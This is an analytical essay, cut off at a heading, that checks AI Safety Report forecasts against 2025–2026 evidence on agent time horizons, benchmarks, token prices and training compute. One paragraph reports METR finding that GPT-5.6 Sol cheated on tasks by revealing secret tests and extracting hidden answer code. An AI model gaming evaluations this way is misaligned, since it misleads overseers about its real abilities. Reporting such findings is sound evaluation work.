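Here h is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives exactly one half when t equals h. The number β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon, the task length at which the curve passes 0.8, is h divided by 4^(1/β).

Bengio and colleagues give time horizons for late 2025 of just over two hours at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. If the first is 125 minutes, five times the second, then β is about 0.86. The curve then predicts 94% success on five-minute tasks, 24% on eight-hour tasks and 15% on tasks that take two working days. A user who needs 99% reliability could trust such an agent only with tasks that take a person at most about 36 seconds.

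A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the agent may finish them much sooner. It describes only the kinds of task in METR's collection, so the agent may not be able to do other work that takes a person two hours.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 50 minutes |
| o3 (2025) | Nearly 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | About 12 hours |
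| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | About a working week |

The first four figures come from emptysqua.re. The last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information. METR measured this last figure on a new set of tasks, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

The original study found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This roughly matches the table, where the horizon grew from two seconds to nearly two hours, almost 12 doublings, in the little over six years between GPT-2 and o3. But the pace was increasing. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for even faster progress, such as reaching an eight-hour horizon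 by that summer, but this did not happen.

According to Faisal, the latest doubling time is about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year. The original study's headline figure was seven months, which multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year. Some news reports in November 2026 instead gave the original figure as four months, which is close to the pace of 2025.

### Why the same agents get different numbers

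In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that agents can "reliably" complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year before. This matches the 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, so "reliably" allows one failure in five. The two-hour figure is for agents of the same period at a 50% success rate. Both figures are correct, but an official who has seen only the half-hour figure will think agents are much less capable than one who has seen only the two-hour figure.

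Which success rate matters depends on the consequences of failure. An agent that succeeds half the time is useful if a programmer can see at once whether its code works, because the programmer can run it again or take over. But if a failure goes unnoticed until customers complain, even 80% is far too low. Bengio and colleagues similarly say that an 80% success rate probably falls short of what many professional settings require. They also note that METR's tasks lack many of the difficulties of ordinary software work, such as incomplete information, limited resources and the need to coordinate with others. In one of their examples, a pop-up advertisement on a website is enough to derail an agent's whole task.

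The choice of tasks also changes the estimated horizon. About 15% of METR's tasks are public and may have been in a model's training data. Leaving these out makes little difference to the 50% horizon for most models, but METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that it cuts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, which would bring 12 hours down to about seven. METR found no sign that the model had cheated on the public tasks. It had done very well on one group of them, and that group had a large influence on the result because the collection contains few long tasks.

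Errors in the human times also distort the horizons. If a one-hour task happened to take the people who tried it four hours, an agent that solves it will seem to have managed a four-hour task. Other tasks will have the opposite error, and together these errors make the fitted curve flatter than it should be. A flatter curve falls below 80% at a shorter task length, which makes the 80% horizon too short. For the best agents, which solve most of the tasks, it also reaches 50% at a longer task length, which makes the 50% horizon too long. METR estimates that correcting for this could lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but cannot rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

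A third difficulty is cheating. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated attempts to cheat. In one task, the model's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, which makes this unflattering finding more credible.

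The measure still has some use despite these problems. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models, the new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error. The growth from minutes to many hours is also far too large for any of these corrections to explain. But a figure such as 12 hours is too uncertain to show whether an agent has passed the one-day mark, let alone whether it can handle a project of several days.

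### From passing tests to code that people accept

SWE-bench, the benchmark behind much of the 2025 edition's evidence, became less informative as scores rose. In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had screened for quality, was no longer useful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains why in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflated their scores, while many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowered scores. A difference of a few points between two leading models may therefore not reflect a difference in programming ability.

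Even a perfect set of tests wouldn't measure whether code is easy for others to read or follows a project's conventions, which matter to maintainers because they have to work with the code for years. Human maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, according to the summary in *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*. The 2026 edition describes a similar study, in which an agent's code worked but needed considerable human effort on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

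The coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026 to try to measure this. It grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it, or accept it into the program (*FrontierCode 2.0*, 2026). In a comparison that Anthropic published in November, its own Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%, which means it still failed to meet a maintainer's standard about half the time (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The score is close to the 45% that the top system achieved on SWE-bench in August 2024, but FrontierCode 2.0 sets a far higher standard.

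### Two very large rewrites

Benchmarks rarely include projects that take weeks, but in 2026 engineers began to use AI agents for much longer projects. One example is Bun, a tool for running programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of websites. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how Claude converted about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to another language, Rust, in 11 days while one engineer supervised. In May 2024, Bengio's example of how much text a model could take in was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could process 30,000 lines.

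In the second project, GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot programming agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer drove most of the work, with support from a team. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

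Both projects would take people far longer than "multi-day" suggests, but they were also unusually well suited to AI. When a programmer or an agent rewrites an existing program, the old version serves as a precise description of what the new one should do. People made the hard decisions about its features years earlier, and both versions can be run on the same input to see whether the results match. An agent that builds a new product has no existing version to follow or test against.

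Engineers write about rewrites that succeed far more often than about those they abandon after two weeks, so these cases show that such rewrites are possible but not how often they work. Anthropic also owns Bun, so in that case the company is describing its own model's work on its own software. However, the code is public and people use it, which makes an exaggerated claim of success fairly easy to expose.

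### What "independently" requires

Whether these rewrites refute the claim depends mostly on what "independently" means. Bengio defines an AI agent as one that acts with "little to no human oversight". On a natural reading, the claim uses "independently" in the same sense, so a supervised project would not count as a counterexample.

But people who work independently usually have supervisors too. A junior engineer may see a manager every day, and colleagues would still say that the engineer had carried out the project. Whether the engineer worked independently depends on what the manager contributed. A manager does part of the work by making the key design decisions and stepping in whenever the engineer gets stuck, but not by setting the goal and approving the result.

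The Bun rewrite converted 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, or about 49,000 lines a day. That is about a hundred lines a minute over an eight-hour day. Nobody can read code that fast, so the supervising engineer cannot have checked most of it line by line and must have relied largely on tests and other automatic checks. Claude must have made most of the small decisions. Still, a few good interventions can save a project, and the number of supervisors is a poor guide to how many interventions there were. It would be more useful to know how often the agent would have failed without help.

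The GitHub project is weaker evidence that agents can work independently. People had much more time to correct mistakes over three and a half months, and the lead engineer had a team to turn to. The project fits better with the claim that AI makes skilled programmers more productive, which trials have tested with mixed results.

### Research projects

The limit claim covered research as well as programming. For research, the 2025 edition relied mainly on RE-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended engineering problems from AI research. Agents and human experts worked on the same problems with the same time limits. The agents did better when given two hours or less, and the experts did better when given eight hours or more. A chart caption in the report gives this result, but the main text says that agents were ahead on tasks "shorter than eight hours". The time allowed varied, but this wording suggests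 that the tasks themselves differed in length.

Agents quickly found a decent solution but gained less from extra time, while people started slowly and kept improving. A multi-day project requires continued progress, so this result supported the claim better than any SWE-bench score could.

The comparison soon stopped being true of the best agents. The 2026 edition still presents it as current evidence, though the agents in it dated from 2024. By March 2026, about a month after that edition came out, Claude Opus 4.6 was scoring so highly on RE-Bench that these tasks alone noticeably lengthened its time horizon. METR judged that the scores seemed legitimate.

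OpenAI has since published figures from its own research staff in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October 2026, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

These figures are hard to reconcile with a time horizon of a week. If agents complete slightly under half of two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon on OpenAI's work is around three hours, less than a tenth of METR's figure. This may partly be because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and answers a computer can check, while tasks inside a company often depend on things nobody has written down. OpenAI's staff may also hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate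 down.

A rough calculation suggests that agents are improving about as fast at real research tasks as on METR's tests, though from a much lower starting point. If success rates fall with task length as steeply as they did in late 2025, a rise from 23% to 46% at the same task length means that the horizon grew about 3.4-fold in seven months, doubling about every four months.

The clearest weakness is judgment. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks without a simple right answer. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which also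 quotes Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who helped write the 2025 and 2026 editions. Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion when it tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on ordinary office tasks from its own staff. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 and Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, so a weak choice of models cannot explain the failure.

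In mathematical research, by contrast, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, and most of the papers the company released in October 2026 needed only a single prompt. Many of these papers would have taken a mathematician much longer than a few days. People chose the problems, as an employer usually does for an employee. Agents can therefore carry out some long research projects by themselves, at least where a computer or an expert can check the answer.

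### When the claim went out of date

| Reading of the claim | Result that overtook it | Lifespan in the 2025 edition | Lifespan in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cannot do most of the work on a multi-day programming project, even under supervision | Bun rewrite, July 2026 | About 17 months | About 5 months |
| AI cannot carry out any multi-day research project by itself | Navier–Stokes solution, 8 September 2026 | 587 days | 217 days |
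| AI cannot finish even half of week-long software tasks with checkable answers | METR's update, 20 November 2026 | 660 days | 290 days |
| AI cannot dependably carry out ordinary multi-day projects, including those that need judgment | None by 5 December 2026 | At least 675 days | At least 305 days |

The first row is the loose reading, which ignores the word "independently". It is therefore too generous to AI, but it is probably closest to what a software company wants to know. A company whose plans in early 2025 assumed that AI could not take on most of a large rewrite had to reconsider them by the summer of 2026.

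The date in the second row depends on the dispute over where OpenAI's approach to Navier–Stokes came from. If people supplied the key idea, the October papers are a safer basis for the date, and the claim lasted 28 days longer. The third row is uncertain because METR had to estimate how long people would need for its longest new tasks. If those estimates are right and success rates fall with task length as steeply as they did in 2025, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would complete about 69% of two-day tasks. "Cannot" would then be clearly wrong, but a manager would still check the agent's work on an important project.

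On the strict reading, the claim still holds. Agents that complete under half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks cannot reliably do its multi-day ones, and Epoch's results support the same conclusion. The interim report's remark that agents are unreliable at tasks with many steps also holds on this reading, though it now takes far more steps to make them fail.

The editions differed in how well they prepared readers for this. The 2025 edition warned of rapid progress in agents, and the International AI Safety Report's *First key update* (2025) repeated the warning that October, describing significant gains in coding and growing autonomy. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues went further and projected that if the length of software tasks agents can complete doubled every seven months, they would handle tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030, with 80% success.

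That projection was too slow. At the same rate, the 50% horizon would have taken about two and a half years to grow from two hours to a 40-hour week, reaching it in spring 2028. METR reported a horizon of that length in November 2026. Greenblatt's faster rate for 2025 was public more than three months before the 2026 edition stopped taking new evidence. Using it would have given a date of summer 2027, which was still more than six months too late.

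## The price of using AI at a given level of ability

The AI use in GitHub's rewrite of its Copilot agent cost about $120,000. That is little compared with a software team's salaries, but few individuals could afford it. A report on what AI can do should include prices, because they determine whether an ability is available to only a few companies or to anyone with a credit card.

### What the early editions recorded

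In the interim report, Bengio covers the running cost of AI as a sign of growing demand. He cites an estimate that inference cost OpenAI $700,000 a day in April 2023, or about $256 million a year, and others suggesting that developers already used more computation to run models than to train them. These totals don't measure the price of an answer, because they rise with the number of users even if each answer gets cheaper. The chapter's review of recent trends doesn't include one for prices. The closest figure is for hardware, where a dollar bought 50 to 200 times as much computation as 15 years earlier, an improvement of 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year.

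Prices were falling much faster than that. Companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of a word. According to Epoch AI, the price of matching GPT-3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from $20 per million tokens in September 2022 to $0.13 in April 2024. The interim report came out after this 150-fold drop but did not mention it.

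In the 2025 edition, Bengio writes that the price of running AI at a given level of capability had fallen by "multiple orders of magnitude". His example is GPT-3, which cost users about $25 per million words in 2022. By 2023, they could get the same performance for almost $1 from Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. That 25-fold fall is only about 1.4 orders of magnitude, so the example is weaker than the claim. More recent prices would have supported the claim better. By October 2024, two months before the edition's evidence cut-off, matching GPT-3's score cost $0.07 per million tokens, nearly 300 times less than in September 2022.

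Bengio gives three caveats. Part of a price drop may come from companies taking a smaller markup, not from changes in the technology. The size of the drop also depends on the benchmark and score chosen. Some models, such as OpenAI's o1-mini, write a long chain of thought that users never see, so a dollar buys fewer readable words than the edition's chart suggests.

### How to measure the price of a fixed ability

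Epoch AI starts with a benchmark score, such as GPT-3's 44% on MMLU. It goes through the models in order of release and keeps each one that reaches the score at a lower price than every earlier model. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of these prices over time. A price that falls by the same percentage every year makes a straight line on this scale, so the slope gives the annual rate of decline.

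With only two prices, the calculation is

annual factor = (old price / new price)^(1/t)

where t is the time between them in years. If exactly one year separates Bengio's two prices, the factor is 25. But the edition gives only the calendar years, and the answer is very sensitive to the dates. From September 2022 to December 2023, t is 1.25 and the factor is 13. If the second price dates from July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2, the factor is 39. Sources also disagree about the prices themselves: Epoch AI lists Llama 2 7B at $0.20 per million tokens in December 2023, or about 27 cents per million words.

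A fitted line is less sensitive to any one price. Epoch AI fitted a line to nine prices between November 2021 and October 2024 for matching GPT-3's score, and the line shows the price falling about 12-fold a year.

### Later estimates are lower

The price of matching GPT-3's score was among the slower to fall. Epoch AI examined many scores on six benchmarks, with data up to February 2025, and found that the price of reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The steepest falls all began after January 2024, and Epoch AI warned that they might not last.

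In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found a much slower decline, of 5- to 10-fold a year, between April 2024 and November 2025. They used more models and skipped the earliest years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also measured the cost of running the whole benchmark instead of the price per token, which matters because newer models use more tokens. Epoch AI had left reasoning models out of its estimate for this reason. It has since called that estimate less than ideal evidence, and its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the fall at "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year.

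Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes, which is a way of testing Bengio's caveat about markups. Anyone can download and host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. If closed models get cheaper faster than open ones, the difference probably comes from shrinking markups. The researchers then removed the effect of cheaper hardware and credited what was left to better algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data. For GPQA Diamond, the science benchmark, their figures multiply out roughly like this:

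5.3 (total) ≈ 1.15 (competition) × 1.43 (hardware) × 3.2 (algorithms)

For competition mathematics, the same calculation gives

11.7 (total) ≈ 2.5 (competition) × 1.43 (hardware) × 3.3 (algorithms)

The algorithmic factor is about the same in both, and competition explains most of the difference. But the 90% interval for the algorithmic factor on GPQA Diamond is wide, from 1.5 to 6.8. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also objects that the estimate rests on two benchmarks and a few open models over a short period. For SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, the data are too sparse to establish that there was any fall.

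*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) has the most recent data, covering February 2024 to October 2026. It uses a regression to compare the prices of models with the same capability, speed and other features, and gives more weight to the models people use most. The adjusted price fell by 71% a year, or a factor of about 3.4.

| Estimate | Period | Price measured | Annual fall |
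|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, first estimate | Up to February 2025 | Per token, without reasoning models | 9- to 900-fold, median 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Per benchmark run | 5- to 10-fold |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | February 2024 to October 2026 | Per token, adjusted for features | About 3.4-fold |

All the estimates show prices falling severalfold a year. They differ in method as much as in period, so the last column does not establish that the decline slowed.

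### Price per word and cost per task

The note that Bengio added to the 2025 edition about OpenAI's o3 seems to point the other way. He writes there that letting a model compute for longer on each problem generally "makes models more expensive to use". Both statements can be true, because

cost per task = price per word × words per task

Suppose a chatbot charges $10 per million words and answers a question in 500 words. The answer costs half a cent. A reasoning model charges only $5 per million words but writes 20,000 words, most of them intermediate steps. Its answer costs 10 cents, which is 20 times as much even though each word costs half as much. AI agents also raise the cost per task. The consultancy Gartner (2026) estimates that they need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot.

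The price per token and the cost of reaching a given score can also move in opposite directions. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Epoch AI calculates that the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in those eight months, which implies that the price per token nearly tripled.

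For the newest and best models, Bengio's statement has held up well. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The range is rough because they had only a few record-holders per benchmark, but costs clearly rose. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, the abstract reasoning test on which o3 made its breakthrough. Holding cost constant cuts the measured rate of progress roughly in half on GPQA Diamond, but makes much less difference on the programming and mathematics benchmarks.

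Toby Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how long the extra cost lasts. Ord, a philosopher, argues that it persists, because a developer pays for training once but somebody has to pay for inference every time the model is used. Epoch AI replies that this compares only models that were the best of their time. If a task costs $50,000 when AI first manages it and the price falls tenfold a year, it costs $500 two years later. Epoch AI admits that the fall may be partly an illusion, since developers often make cheap models by training them to imitate expensive ones, and such models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work. Epoch AI's reply is the better guide for most users, because they don't always need the best model, but Ord's point applies to those who do.

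### DeepSeek R1

Bengio's note on o3 includes R1 as a counterexample. The Chinese company DeepSeek released this reasoning model in January 2025, just before the edition came out, and Bengio cites it as evidence that researchers were making reasoning cheaper. Many people remember R1's release as the moment when AI prices collapsed. The newsletter Tech Economics, for example, writes that DeepSeek charged 90% less than its established rivals and that everyone had to follow.

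The price data support only part of this story. The steepest falls in Epoch AI's data began a year before R1. DeepSeek also released V3, which is not a reasoning model, before R1, on 26 December 2024, three weeks after the edition's cut-off. V3 cost $0.48 per million tokens and scored slightly higher on GPQA Diamond than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had launched at $6 six months earlier. In February 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash beat V3's score at $0.18. Google may have been responding to DeepSeek, but the timing alone can't show that, and a company can hardly develop a new model in six weeks.

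Rivals also did not generally respond by cutting the prices of models already on sale. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data of a closed model's price changing. Usually a company releases a better or cheaper model, and customers leave the old one. As a result, an old model can cost more than a better new one. In April 2026, Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, found that businesses paid an average of $2.31 per million tokens for GPT-4o, which was almost two years old, and $1.42 for the far better GPT-5.5.

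R1 matters more because it weakened the case that strong reasoning would stay expensive and therefore rare, which a policymaker could reasonably have assumed in December 2024. Bengio was right to add the correction within weeks.

### Why bills rose while prices fell

A company's AI bill is the number of tokens it uses multiplied by the average price it pays per token. That average falls more slowly than the price of a given level of ability, because customers move to better models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports that the average price paid falls by 17% a year, while the price of a given level of ability falls by 71%.

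Use grew much faster than prices fell. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* (2026) reports that businesses' average monthly token spending rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, and that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. A few heavy users account for much of the spending. According to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, the median firm spends $11.38 per employee per month, about the cost of one chatbot subscription, while the top 1% of firms spend $7,449.

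This changed in the second half of 2026. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) shows that the average price businesses paid fell 41% between March and early September, from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens. Roytburg's *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. Some employers also steered staff away from the most expensive models. In August, spending per employee at the top 1% of firms fell by almost a tenth, though Ramp notes that many engineers take that month off. Phillips's *The AI boom has a new complication* (2026) explains that agents also lower the average price because they reread a lot of saved text, for which AI companies charge much less.

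Higher use could still raise total spending slightly despite the price cuts. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price fell 39% in a month and that spending rose 8%. The changes in use and price imply a similar rise of about 9% (1.79 × 0.61 ≈ 1.09).

These are averages over a changing mix of models, so they don't measure the price of a fixed ability. They also don't show that AI became cheaper to provide. The interim report described shortages of advanced chips and high-bandwidth memory, and in 2026 computing power was still scarce enough that the rental price of AI chips rose while token prices fell. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, Bengio's caveat about markups matters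 more in 2026 than when he wrote it. If companies are accepting losses to lower prices, those prices can rise again when they stop.

### Right about the past, silent about the future

The 2025 edition's main statement about prices was correct, and later results could not make it outdated because it describes a fall that had already happened. The statement about reasoning was also correct. The interim report was incomplete on this point.

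The 2025 edition's weakness is that it doesn't connect its two statements. The key information box in its chapter on future capabilities says that AI had become "more affordable to use" since the interim report. That was true for any given level of ability, but the best results were getting more expensive, and an official who read only the box would not have known this.

The section on price trends also covers only the past, though forecasts existed. In November 2024, before the cut-off, the investment firm a16z expected inference costs to keep falling, perhaps more slowly. Bengio also had the numbers for a rough projection. The same box gives yearly improvements of 1.3-fold in hardware and about threefold in training algorithms. Multiplying these gives a projected price drop of about fourfold a year, close to what the later studies found. The projection would have needed a caveat, because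 training efficiency is not the same as the efficiency of running a model, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that the two have improved at similar rates.

If prices fell fourfold a year, a task that cost $3,000 with o3 in December 2024 would cost about $190 two years later. If they fell tenfold a year, it would cost $30. A government worried about a dangerous ability could have used such a projection to estimate how long high prices would keep most people from using it.

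## Forecasts of training compute and the pace of progress to the end of 2026

Both early editions projected how much compute the largest training runs would use by the end of 2026, though neither forecast prices. This is the clearest dated projection in the reports, and its target date is the end of this month. The interim report projected that, if trends continued, developers would train some models with 40 to 100 times the compute of the largest models published in 2023, using methods 3 to 20 times as efficient. The 2025 edition put the two figures at roughly 100 and 27.

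### Compounding the growth rates

Both editions of the International AI Safety Report estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so the total growth by the end of 2026 depends on the starting date. The interim report is inconsistent about that date. Its summary compares 2026 models with those published in 2023, while its chapter on future capabilities compares them with models "currently published", meaning as of May 2024.

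| Start of the count | Years to the end of 2026 | Growth at fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Release of GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.8 | About 190 times |
| End of 2023 | 3 | 64 times |
| Interim report, May 2024 | 2.6 | 38 times |

The last row nearly matches the bottom of the interim range. The efficiency range is also consistent with counting from May 2024, since growth of 1.5- to 3-fold a year for 2.6 years gives roughly 3- to 18-fold. The 2025 edition uses threefold a year for three years, which gives 27-fold. One passage in it also gives GPT-4 as the baseline, although fourfold annual growth since GPT-4's release would give almost twice the edition's figure of 100.

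The two parts of the projection multiply:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency

Multiplying the forecast growth in compute by the forecast gain in training efficiency gives a range of 120 (40 × 3) to 2,000 (100 × 20) for the interim report, and 2,700 (100 × 27) for the 2025 report. The 2025 report therefore forecast that matching the largest training run of 2026 with 2023's methods would take 2,700 times the compute of 2023's largest run.

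### The largest known training run

In September 2026, Epoch AI listed the training run for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Whether Grok 4 falls inside the projected range depends on which 2023 model is the baseline. Training Grok 4 took 50 times as much compute as training Inflection-2, the largest 2023 model with a published figure, and that ratio is inside the interim range. OpenAI never published a figure for GPT-4, but a common outside estimate is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would make the ratio only 25, below the range. If Google's Gemini Ultra used more compute than GPT-4, the ratio is even lower.

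Both editions of the International AI Safety Report allow for a twofold error in estimates of training compute, and a fivefold error for recent models whose developers published no figure, such as GPT-4. An error of up to twofold in the estimate for Grok 4 would put its training compute anywhere from 25 to 100 times that of Inflection-2. If the estimate for GPT-4 is also off by up to fivefold, Grok 4's compute could be anywhere from 2.5 to 250 times GPT-4's, though reaching either end would take two large errors in opposite directions.

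For some models whose developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores. This method can overestimate the compute used for a model that scores well because of better algorithms. Researchers also can't use these estimates to determine whether compute caused the better scores.

Grok 4 came out 28 months after GPT-4. Fourfold growth a year over that period gives a factor of 25, which matches the estimated ratio of their training compute. So compute was growing about as fast as Bengio assumed until at least mid-2025. Another year at that rate would have brought the largest run to 100 times GPT-4's compute by July 2026. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. At fivefold growth, the largest run would have reached 100 times GPT-4's compute about two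 months earlier.

Epoch AI still knew of no training run larger than Grok 4's 14 months after that model's release. It seems more likely that companies stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to notice a larger run than that growth in training compute stalled, because the hardware for one existed.

In the interim report, Bengio notes that a data centre with a 960-megawatt supply could power a training run using about 100 times as much compute as GPT-4's. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's September overview, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, has a power capacity of about 1,100 megawatts and the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, each of which can do about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, the site could complete 2 × 10^27 operations, 100 times the estimate for GPT-4, in about 83 days.

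The money was available too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At an annual rate, that is about 90 times the $433 million it spent in 2023. But this spending also covers experiments and serving customers, so it doesn't show that Anthropic paid for one enormous training run.

The projection is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. It covers models that developers train, whether or not they release them, so the evidence may arrive well after the deadline. The trend will also get harder to sustain. Longer training runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, and if developers stop lengthening them, growth could slow after 2027 unless they add chips faster.

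The efficiency half of the projection is even harder to check. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* supports Bengio's rate, with models becoming three times cheaper to develop each year. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* estimates that the compute needed to match an earlier model's abilities falls much faster, by 44 to 60 times a year. Over three years, even the lower rate would compound to about 85,000-fold, compared with 27-fold at Bengio's rate. The two estimates measure different things, and matching an existing ability is easier than reaching a new one. The answer therefore depends heavily on what "efficiency" means, and Bengio did mark the efficiency rate as the more uncertain half of his projection.

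### What an open range costs

Bengio warned in the 2025 edition that nobody knew how well extra compute would translate into better capabilities. Both editions say only that progress could range from "slowly" to "extremely rapidly". No outcome could contradict that range, but forecasters have a way to assess how useful it is.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, compares the probabilities in a forecast with what happened. For each possible outcome, take the probability that the forecaster gave it, subtract 1 if it happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the sum of these squares:

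Brier score = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast that was certain of the wrong outcome scores 2. Bengio gave no probabilities, so the closest equivalent is to treat the three speeds as equally likely. Whatever happens, that forecast scores

(1/3 − 1)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.67

Now suppose that another forecaster gave slow progress 10%, rapid progress 30% and extremely rapid progress 60%.

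| Outcome | Equal thirds | 10/30/60 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.67 | 1.26 |
| Rapid | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Extremely rapid | 0.67 | 0.26 |

The second forecaster scores much better than the first if progress is extremely rapid and worse otherwise. The second forecaster's average score is 0.54 if the 10/30/60 probabilities are well founded, which is better than assigning equal probabilities would give, but 0.79 if all three speeds are equally likely, which is worse.

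The range in the reports is not enough for a government to decide when to prepare, because it is compatible with both a low and a high chance of extremely rapid progress. For example, a government that needs two years to build an agency that can test AI systems may reasonably wait for more evidence if that chance is 5%, but should start hiring if it is 60%.

Bengio had reasons for leaving the range open. Experts disagreed, and the interim report notes that there was no agreed method for predicting the pace of progress. But he could have asked the 75 contributors for their probabilities and published the spread without implying a consensus. The 2025 edition moved further from a forecast, stating that the available evidence, as well as expert opinion, supported all three speeds. Only Bengio's late note on o3 leaned towards continued or faster progress.

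Neither edition's chapter on future capabilities defines the three speeds, but both describe the progress of recent years as rapid. If the pace before May 2024 counts as rapid, a much faster pace should count as extremely rapid.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

To compare the pace of progress before and after May 2024, researchers need a measure that covers several years. Epoch AI points out that the best models reach the top of a single benchmark's scale within one to three years, which is too short. Its Epoch Capabilities Index solves this by combining many benchmarks.

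Each model gets one capability score, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a, which describes how quickly results improve as models get more capable. The expected result follows an S-shaped curve:

expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Suppose an old model was tested only on an easy benchmark and a new model only on a hard one. If several other models were tested on both, their results show how much harder the second benchmark is, which puts the old and new models on one scale.

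The index's scale is arbitrary. According to Globaia, a site that charts the index, Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the difference between two scores is meaningful. Epoch AI also refits the whole index as new results come in, which can move old scores by a few points. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that Google DeepMind funded and took part in the work behind the index. This is a possible conflict of interest, though the models now at the top come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

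### Which speed occurred

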